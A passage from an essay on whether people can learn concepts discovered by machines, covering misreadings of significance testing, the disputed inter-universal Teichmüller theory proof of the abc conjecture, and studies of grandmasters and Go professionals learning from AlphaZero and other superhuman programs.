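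Fisher's method, which he presented to researchers in a 1925 handbook, begins with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the fertilizer has no effect. The researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, because the data would be surprising if the fertilizer did nothing. As a rule of thumb, he called results with p-values below 0.05 significant. He later insisted that no fixed threshold could replace a scientist's judgement of the particular case.

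In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a rival to Fisher's theory. They wanted a rule for choosing between two stated hypotheses that would keep errors rare over many repetitions. Before the experiment, the researcher sets how often the rule may reject each hypothesis when it is true. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) illustrates the difference between the theories with a researcher who sets both error rates at 10%. For Neyman and Pearson, p-values of 0.06 and 0.001 would then lead to the same decision, so the difference between them doesn't matter, whereas for Fisher 0.001 is much stronger evidence.

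Psychologists learned neither theory in its original form. Textbook writers combined the two into a single procedure, usually without mentioning that the theories' originators disagreed. The student always states a null hypothesis of no difference and, if the p-value is below 5%, rejects it and accepts the research hypothesis. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this the null ritual and point out that Fisher would have rejected every part of it.

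### Why a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis

A p-value is the probability of the data given the null hypothesis, which can be very different from the probability of the hypothesis given the data. A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true. Gigerenzer and colleagues show this difference with an HIV test for people in no known risk group. About 1 in 10,000 of these people is infected, and the test is positive for 99.9% of infected people and 0.01% of uninfected people.

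A man from this group tests positive. The null hypothesis is that he is not infected. If that is true, the probability of a positive result is 0.0001. This p-value is 500 times smaller than the usual threshold, so a researcher following the ritual would confidently conclude that he has the virus.

To find the probability that he is infected, imagine testing 10,000 such people. One of them is infected and almost certainly tests positive. Of the 9,999 others, 0.01% also test positive, which is about one person. There are two positive results, and only one comes from an infected person. In symbols,

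P(not infected | positive) = (0.9999 × 0.0001) / (0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50.

The null hypothesis is therefore as likely to be true as false, although the p-value is 0.0001.

If the man instead comes from a group in which one person in ten is infected, the result means something different. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 are infected and 999 of them test positive, while the other 9,000 produce about 0.9 false positives. The probability that he is not infected is roughly 0.0009. The test and the p-value are the same as before, and only the share of infected people has changed. To get from a p-value to the probability of a hypothesis, a researcher needs to know how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and a significance test doesn't provide that.

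### How psychologists adopted the method

*The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing as the Gold Standard* (Arshinoff, 2024) summarizes Raymond Hubbard and Patricia Ryan's count of articles in 12 psychology journals over about a century. Until 1940, most articles with quantitative data did not test for significance. P-values appeared in half of such articles by sometime in the 1950s and in more than 90% in later decades. The textbooks of the 1940s already taught the combined procedure.

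Many psychologists were anxious for others to see their field as a science, and before the 1940s they had often judged one another's work by loose criteria such as plausibility. A statistical rule that gave every researcher the same answer looked more objective. Editors then reinforced the use of this rule. Arthur Melton, who edited a leading experimental journal, made significance tests a condition of publication, and followers of B. F. Skinner, who ran a different style of experiment, had to found their own journal.

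The growth of universities after the Second World War probably helped too. In *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, Ting (2026) argues that American science was expanding so quickly that it favoured methods people could apply without expert judgement, and that the procedure spread because textbook writers had removed the difficult parts. Arshinoff's Canadian evidence fits this explanation. Canadian university enrolment rose from 40,000 to 50,000 a year during the war to more than 80,000 in 1948, and Queen's University gave one-year teaching contracts to people with only a master's or bachelor's degree. Inexperienced lecturers with full classrooms would understandably prefer teaching a fixed procedure to explaining a dispute between Fisher and Neyman, though neither author can show how psychologists would have analysed their data if universities had grown more slowly.

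### What the users believe

*Misinterpretations of Significance* (Haller and Krauss, 2002) tested how well psychologists at six German universities understood significance testing. The participants were 44 students who had passed at least one statistics course, 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who taught statistics. They all read about an experiment that compared two groups and gave a p-value of 0.01, then marked six statements about the result as true or false. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible. Every student accepted at least one of them, as did 90% of the lecturers and professors and 80% of the statistics teachers.

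In *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, Hefter (2026) gave nearly the same questionnaire to 157 psychology undergraduates in Germany, all of whom had taken a statistics course. This time, 98.1% made at least one mistake. The table shows the percentage who accepted each statement in each study.

| False statement | Students, 2002 | Lecturers, 2002 | Statistics teachers, 2002 | Students, 2026 |
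|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result absolutely disproves the null hypothesis | 34 | 15 | 10 | 48 |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 | 33 |
| The result absolutely proves the experimental hypothesis | 20 | 13 | 10 | 31 |
| You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 | 63 |
| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that this is wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 | 55 |
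| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 | 56 |

The headline figures exaggerate the problem slightly. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept at least one of the six 98% of the time, so a score of 98% or 100% does not distinguish a firm false belief from guessing. The average number of errors is more informative, and a coin-tosser would average three. The students of 2002 accepted 2.5 false statements, the lecturers 2.0 and the statistics teachers 1.9, while Hefter's students accepted about 2.9. The statistics teachers were better than their students at rejecting claims of absolute proof, but they did worst of all on the fifth statement. That statement is easy to confuse with a true one, because Neyman and Pearson's method controls how often a researcher rejects true null hypotheses in the long run but does not give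 the chance that a particular rejection is mistaken.

Hefter also asked the students how certain they were, and scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Only 36% of students had a negative average, and many had no clear idea of what a p-value is. But on the fourth statement, which tests for the misreading that the HIV example refutes, 51% were wrong with at least some confidence.

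The same errors appear far beyond German psychology departments. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people with long statistical training. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. The reviewers also criticise some of the questionnaires, including one that asked what a p-value means and offered three answers, all wrong. Such errors make the exact percentages less reliable and suggest that some researchers who study these misreadings share them.

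The concept itself does not seem to be the difficulty. Half of Hefter's students read a text of about 400 words that explained the errors and contrasted significance testing with methods that do give the probability of a hypothesis. Their average score rose from about 0.2 to 1.3, while the scores of students who read an unrelated text barely changed. The students took the second test immediately afterwards, so the gain may not have lasted, and 1.3 is still far below 4. Even so, a session of about ten minutes corrected some of the errors that remained after a whole statistics course.

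### Spread without understanding

Significance testing is as widespread as any method in science. Researchers can calculate p-values correctly, usually with software, but applying the concept correctly to new cases is harder. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment on whether five- and six-year-olds judge the area of rectangles by adding height and width or by multiplying them. The experimenters treated adding as the null hypothesis, obtained a non-significant result and concluded that children add. Later researchers worked out what each rule predicted and found that the children's answers were closer to multiplying. If the children were multiplying, the original test had less than a one in ten chance of detecting it.

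The experimenters carried out the procedure correctly but did not notice that it was unsuited to their question. Someone who knows only the steps of a method cannot tell when it will mislead, and the same applies to Go players who copy a program's moves without knowing the reasons for them. If people adopted a machine-learned concept in this way, they might use it successfully for years and teach it to others, and its popularity would look like evidence that they understood it. Anyone who hopes to make decisions with concepts from microscope AI needs to understand those concepts, because the important decisions are likely to include unfamiliar cases.

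Significance testing still supports the argument from precedent in one respect. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson understood what they had made, and many statisticians do today, so people can grasp the concept even though most of its users have not. With a machine-learned concept, there might be nobody who already understands it and can explain it to others.

### Geometry and statistics on the four tests

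Both concepts had human authors, but this helped them less than it helped quantum mechanics. Lobachevsky and Bolyai could not get others to consider their work. Fisher was famous and still writing while the null ritual spread, and in 1956 he ridiculed the use of a fixed threshold as "absurdly academic", but this had little effect on psychologists. Heisenberg's colleagues had worked on the theory with him, whereas most psychologists learned Fisher's ideas from textbooks that did not name him, so they had no reason to ask what he had meant.

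On the test of statement, geometry shows that a short explicit form with reasons is not enough for acceptance. Lobachevsky and Bolyai supplied axioms and proofs from the start, but mathematicians accepted their geometry only after Beltrami connected it with something they already trusted. The statistical procedure takes a few lines to state, while the reasons for it include two conflicting theories and a long list of assumptions about how the researcher collected the data. Ting notes that textbooks stress the effect of sample size, which is easy to demonstrate, and routinely leave out other assumptions that may matter as much. The brief statement helped the method spread and made it easier to omit the reasons.

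Both concepts are small. A student of non-Euclidean geometry changes one axiom and keeps every theorem of Euclid's that does not depend on it, and the definition of a p-value fits in a sentence. Size therefore cannot explain why mathematicians took decades to accept non-Euclidean geometry or why psychologists misread their statistical tests. A concept may still have to be small for people to absorb it, since neither case involves a large one.

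Mathematicians were not rushed, since they had nearly forty years to consider a single new geometry. Psychologists also had only one new method to learn, but after the war the number of students grew faster than the number of qualified teachers. This shortage may explain how the errors entered the classroom in the 1940s and 1950s, but it does not explain why they are still there in 2026, after teachers have had some eighty years to improve their lessons on a definition that has not changed. For much of that time, editors asked authors for a p-value, and authors could publish one without knowing what it meant.

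## Inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a human theory that did not spread

Quantum mechanics, non-Euclidean geometry and significance testing all had human authors and all spread, so they cannot show whether a human author is enough to make a concept learnable. Inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) is a better test because it has a human author but did not spread. Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released it in August 2012 and said it proved the abc conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. He maintains that the disputed part of the proof is simple. Fourteen years later, a team that has studied it with help from one of his colleagues can't tell whether the proof has a gap or they have failed to understand it.

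### The abc conjecture

The conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c*, where the three numbers are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, with each prime counted once. Usually *d* is larger than *c*. In 4 + 5 = 9, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30. In 1 + 8 = 9 the only primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. This happens because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 is 3 × 3, but the 2 and the 3 are each counted only once in *d*.

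There are infinitely many exceptions. For instance, 9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 is always divisible by 8, so *d* is smaller than *c* in every sum of the form 1 + (9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) = 9<sup>*n*</sup>. In the form given by O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the conjecture is that for every ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums meet the slightly stricter standard *c* > *d*<sup>1+ε</sup>. If ε is 0.1, 1 + 8 = 9 still counts as an exception, because 6<sup>1.1</sup> is about 7.2, but 5 + 27 = 32, where *d* is 30, does not, because 30<sup>1.1</sup> is about 42.

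### Mochizuki's theory

Mochizuki set out the theory in four papers that run to several hundred pages and depend on his earlier work. His progress report *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) lists 17 earlier papers whose results the theory uses, one of them 123 pages long. Much of the vocabulary is new. For example, the abstract of *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III* (2018 version) introduces a "log-theta-lattice", a two-dimensional diagram of objects called Hodge theaters, each a miniature model of ordinary arithmetic geometry.

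The progress report also gives a toy version of the central idea. Take two copies of the whole numbers, one red and one blue, and match each blue number with the red number that is its cube. Blue 2 then matches red 8, and blue 3 matches red 27. The matching preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 and 8 × 27 = 216, the cube of 6. It does not preserve addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 but 8 + 27 = 35, and the cube of 5 is 125.

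The height of a number here means its logarithm, so cubing a number triples its height, and raising it to the power *N* multiplies its height by *N*. If someone could reconstruct enough of both copies from what they share, they might show that a height *h* and the larger height *Nh* differ by at most some error *E*. Then (*N* − 1)*h* would be at most *E*, so *h* would be at most *E*/(*N* − 1), which would limit the size of the original number. This is impossible for ordinary whole numbers, because they can be as large as we like. Mochizuki says his theory achieves it for elliptic curves, a type of equation that mathematicians can construct from *a*, *b* and *c*. Limiting the curve's height limits the size of *c*, which is what the abc conjecture requires.

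### Six years of attempts to learn it

The number theorist Ivan Fesenko started reading the papers as soon as he heard about them but found them impossible to understand. According to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, even the people whose expertise was closest to Mochizuki's were just as lost. That November, O'Neil argued that the conjecture remained unproved because an argument becomes a proof only when its author can convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job.

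In December 2015 many arithmetic geometers who were new to the theory met in Oxford to learn it. One of them, Kiran Kedlaya, lectured on the 123-page paper. On the first slide of *The étale theta function of S. Mochizuki* (2015), he warned that "no true understanding of IUT should be inferred". In a later statement, included in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he recalled the workshop as enlightening but not a breakthrough.

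### The objection to Corollary 3.12

Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, and in September 2018 they published their objection. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reported that Stix called what they had found a "serious, unfixable gap". Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, where Mochizuki compares the two heights.

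The toy version roughly illustrates the objection. If red 5 and blue 5 are the same number, then the matching also makes 5 the same as 125. Avoiding a contradiction requires allowing an error as large as 2*h*, the difference between the heights of 5 and 125. The inequality then becomes 3*h* ≤ *h* + 2*h*, which is true for every number and so puts no limit on *h*. Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged copies that his argument keeps apart.

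James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the critics' view. In a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he compares Mochizuki's use of labels to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on separate computers, so that neither reports an error. In this analogy, Scholze and Stix ran both halves on one computer. Kedlaya, however, concluded from talking to experts that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication, and he regards the question as open.

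The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the four papers in February 2020 and published them in March 2021, but this changed few minds. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argued that the original proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix were also mistaken, and that his own theory supplies what is missing. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts this.

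### Attempts to check it by computer

In March 2026 ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced Project LANA, which aims to settle the matter by writing the theory in Lean. Its members had already been working in earnest for a year and a half. They included Kedlaya, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had led the team that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean between December 2020 and July 2022. Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, was responsible for explaining the theory to the others. After more than a year of bootcamps in four countries, he wrote that many of them still felt there was an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

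According to the project's July interim report, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the obstacle is that Mochizuki's papers treat two calculations as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. The team suspended judgement on whether the explanation is missing or they have not understood the theory deeply enough.

In the report, the team also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what is wrong. They accept that Scholze and Stix's version of the argument fails, but say that Mochizuki intended to make the comparison differently, in a way that depends on an equivalence that is not obviously false but that they cannot prove. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit thinks this difference matters little. Replying to a reader who quotes these passages in Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), he says that both groups found the argument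 breaking down at the same step and that nobody has supplied the missing reason. Woit says he is not an expert, but he is right that the published papers do not contain a proof that other specialists can follow. The interim report leaves open whether someone could repair them.

Mochizuki has his own Lean project. He said in April that his code already records the logic of the final part of the proof, although it is only a skeleton and not ready for release. A skeleton can show that the conclusion follows if each component works as described, but the dispute is about whether they do. The mathematician Timothy Chow, also commenting on Woit's blog, points out that a complete Lean proof of the conjecture would end the argument, but failure to produce one would not, because Mochizuki could blame the people who wrote the code.

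Project LANA's difficulty with IUT is that it first has to find out what the argument is, not that Lean is too slow for large proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude took eleven days to complete a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, another famous result in number theory, but mathematicians had agreed for decades on how that proof works.

### Why perfectoid spaces spread

Scholze introduced a difficult new theory of his own in the same branch of mathematics at almost the same time. He posted his first paper on perfectoid spaces in 2011, while a doctoral student. Their starting point is an easy case of the problem in Mochizuki's toy version. Cubing does respect addition if we look only at remainders after division by 3. For example, 35 and 125, which disagreed above, both leave a remainder of 2. The same is true of *p*th powers and remainders after division by *p*, for any prime *p*. Perfectoid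 spaces let mathematicians translate some problems about ordinary arithmetic into a setting where *p*th powers always respect addition. Sometimes they had already solved the corresponding problem there.

Specialists could begin with a single paper of under 100 pages that extended a theorem they had known since 1979. Mochizuki's readers had to take on much more at the start. He describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which people will not study his four papers until they are confident that the theory is correct, but cannot judge that until they have studied them.

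Perfectoid spaces also proved useful immediately. Scholze used them in his first paper to prove new cases of the weight-monodromy conjecture, which other people already cared about. In 2016 Yves André used them to settle the direct summand conjecture, an algebra question that had been open for more than 40 years. They have since reached mathematical logic, where the workshop report *Model Theory and Arithmetic* describes new approaches to perfectoid fields. IUT's best-known application is the abc conjecture, so nobody can use that result as independent evidence that the theory works.

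Other people soon began explaining perfectoid spaces. A winter school in Arizona taught them to graduate students in 2017, and in 2019 Commelin, Kevin Buzzard and Patrick Massot wrote the definition in Lean. There are plenty of explanations of IUT too, and *Guides on the IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* lists surveys, lectures and videos. But Hoshi had more time to explain the theory to his listeners than a survey allows, and he still could not get many of them past the point where they were stuck. A sympathetic colleague is evidently not always enough to spread a theory, although Born did turn Heisenberg's obscure paper into something physicists could learn within months.

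Finally, specialists agreed that Scholze's theory was correct. This may be the most important difference, since few people will spend years on a proof they believe is broken. But the 2018 objection to inter-universal Teichmüller theory cannot explain why the theory was already failing to spread in 2012 and 2015. Its size and lack of early results may be to blame, but so may a missing step in the proof, which would have baffled readers from the beginning. Fast-moving research was not the problem, as mathematicians have had fourteen years to learn this one theory.

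The case therefore shows that having a human author does not guarantee that other experts can learn a theory, or even find out whether there is anything to learn, but it does not prove that a correct human theory can be too hard for other people to learn. Parts of the theory may still spread. Boyd reports that some mathematicians with no interest in the abc conjecture are studying techniques from the papers for use elsewhere.

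### The theories missing from the list

People who argue from precedent choose examples from theories that became famous because people absorbed them. The success rate in such a list is 100% by construction, whatever the rate was among all the difficult theories ever proposed, including any failures we have forgotten.

| Successes remembered | Failures forgotten | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
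| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |

The list of ten looks the same in every row, so we can't use it to determine which row we are in. It does prove that people sometimes absorb foreign concepts. But the optimistic meta-induction of Boudry and colleagues needs more than that, because it uses past successes to predict what will happen to the next theory.

An optimist can reply that many of the forgotten theories were wrong. People have no reason to absorb a false theory, so its disappearance isn't evidence of a limit on human understanding. If 80 of the 90 failures in the last row were wrong, people absorbed ten of the 20 correct theories, and the success rate rises from 10% to 50%. Some of the other ten may still be absorbed. Lobachevsky's geometry would have counted as a failure in 1860, three decades after he published it.

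This reply is reasonable, but it requires some way of knowing that a theory was wrong other than the fact that nobody absorbed it. Otherwise the optimist can exclude every failure from the count, which brings the success rate back to 100% by definition. Mathematicians usually discover that a theory is wrong by understanding it well enough to find the mistake. If they give up before then, as most readers of IUT did, historians have no verdict on whether the theory was right.

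Error also can't explain why people fail to take up a machine-written proof that Lean has checked, because the proof's correctness no longer depends on anyone understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, treats human understanding of the AI-written results of October 2026 as still to come. If it never comes, errors in the proofs will not be the reason.

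## Chess and Go: what players learned from superhuman programs

Chess and Go programs beat the best human players, so their skill is not in doubt, whereas specialists cannot tell whether inter-universal Teichmüller theory is wrong or just too hard for them. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human Go player has reached 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player beats another, while the program AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. If players fail to learn something from such a program, the cause is not an error in the program.

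The strongest programs also learned without human teachers. The AI company DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its chess program, by having it play against itself, starting with only the rules. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found counterparts of many human chess concepts in its internal activity. This overlap gives people somewhere to start, but the argument from precedent is about the concepts they lack, which may lie deeper in a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

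### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) have come closest so far to directly testing microscope AI. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internals and taught them to four of the world's best chess players.

The researchers first checked whether players were likely to learn anything new from AlphaZero. They ran positions from its games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that selects moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones by this measure, so the 3–5% difference seems to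 come from how the network processes them.

To find individual concepts, the researchers used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations, or lines, and prefers the one with the best prospects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activity, written as a vector **v**, and that a plan based on the concept increases the activity in that direction. They therefore compared the preferred line with a worse one that AlphaZero had also considered. If **z**⁺ is the network's activity at some point in the better line and **z**⁻ is its activity at the same depth in the worse line, the concept must satisfy

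**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every depth. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality points the other way.) Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, a type in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. A computer can therefore solve it reliably even though the layers in question have 16,384 neurons.

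The calculation is easy to follow with two neurons. Suppose their activity along the two lines is as follows.

| Moves into the line | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

A vector of zeros satisfies the condition trivially, so we require the better line to score at least 1 more than the worse line. For **v** = (*a*, *b*), this means 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1 and 2*a* + *b* ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 4*a* ≥ 2, so *a* is at least 1/2, and the smallest solution is **v** = (1/2, 0). The plan increases whatever the first neuron responds to, and the second neuron is irrelevant. The vector (0, −1) passes the first comparison but fails the second. Extra comparisons rule out accidental solutions like this one, so Schut and colleagues also used worse lines that branched off later in the game.

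The same vector can then pick out other positions that involve the concept, which are those where the better line scores higher than the worse one. If the activity in a new position is (5, 0) for the better line and (3, 4) for the worse one, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the position is an example. If the activity is (1, 6) and (2, 2), the scores are 0.5 and 1, so it is not. No one had to say what the concept was at any stage. The researchers called the examples prototypes and used them as chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's line as the solution.

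### Two filters

The method produced many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to a single position. To favour advanced concepts, the researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. Training on prototypes taught the student the concept faster and even improved its play in random positions more than the control training did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that AlphaZero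 had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from directions typical of grandmasters' games, then from directions typical of AlphaZero's. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many they used, which removed 27.1% of those left. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

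A concept can pass the novelty filter even if its reconstruction from human games is only slightly worse than from AlphaZero's games, so the score does not prove that grandmasters lack it. It is more persuasive that the grandmasters described moves as "something new" and "not natural", and missed most of the solutions before any teaching.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they attempted four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and in the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

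| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their published counts imply a larger standard error, at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. With that larger error, the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker.

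One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

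Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, so they can follow each solution. It is harder to say what the two solutions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes. They accept that this description may be incomplete, and it would also fit many other chess positions. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles afterwards, up from none of four before.

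The players may have learned something more general than the 13 concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players, because they search for unobvious ideas all the time. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero solutions between the two tests could have settled the question, since any extra gain from the prototypes would then have come from the concepts. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison with the student network but not with people, which would have required recruiting more world champions.

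In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the same researchers concluded that AlphaZero's additional knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". In the published version, they call the human study a proof of concept, which is a fairer description. The study shows that people can probably pick up at least some machine-learned concepts from examples alone. That is more than Schwartz's pessimism about such concepts would suggest.

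### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

The study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because its teachability filter selected those easiest to teach. Before any grandmaster saw the concepts, the researchers discarded any that a student could not learn from a few dozen examples. The result would look the same whether such concepts were rare or accounted for most of AlphaZero's strength. A list of famous scientific revolutions has the same defect, because it includes only concepts that people managed to learn.

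The discarded 97.6% may also include many concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero had mastered, because Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their choice of a student that did not already know the concept. Other discarded vectors may have been noise, so the figure is not the share of concepts that are unteachable. People also may not be able to learn everything the student learned. The student was an earlier version of the same network and could adjust the same neurons as its teacher, and grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts it had learned. People might also be able to learn some concepts that the student could not. Finally, the search was limited to concepts that form a single direction in the network and explain a plan on their own.

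*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) reports that an existing method extracted patterns from a Go network that usually involved too many stones for people to learn much from them. The researchers therefore designed a method that extracts simpler patterns, and examined the results with professional players. This is a sensible way to make teaching material, but a method designed to find simple patterns will find them whether or not they account for much of the network's play.

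To estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts cannot be taught to people, researchers would have to try to teach people a random sample of all the concepts they extracted, including those the student failed to learn. The gap in playing strength between people and programs does not measure this, because part of the gap comes from calculation. A program examines far more lines than a person can, so a player who shared all of AlphaZero's concepts could still lose to it.

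### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have all had the chance to learn from machines. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Players could study AlphaGo's games immediately, and from 2017 they could run a program of similar design themselves.

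In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. Their quality index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

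They counted a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves nobody had recorded before. Novelty should decline over time, since each recorded game leaves fewer new sequences for later players to find.

The quality of players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016–17. Novelty jumped at the same time, as players became more willing to try new moves. They also became much better at choosing them. The quality of the first new move in each game rose by 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for all other moves. The first new move had been on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the superhuman programs, but was only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

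Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, move quality was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have restricted the soldiers' practice in other ways, but the comparison makes a general trend in the game an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

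The timing suggests that players learned from the programs' analysis and not just from their games. Players had AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but their own moves improved only once they could run a program and see how it assessed the alternatives. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise concludes that people seem to make better decisions when they can observe a program's reasoning process, which in Go consists of calculated lines and winning chances. A player who wonders why a move is bad can play it on the screen and see how the program would exploit it.

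### Whether players understood or memorised

Professionals could have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of this explanation.

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games have left every recorded sequence, so a player can't have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
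- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised line would no longer help. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new. The rise in human novelty hardly changed.

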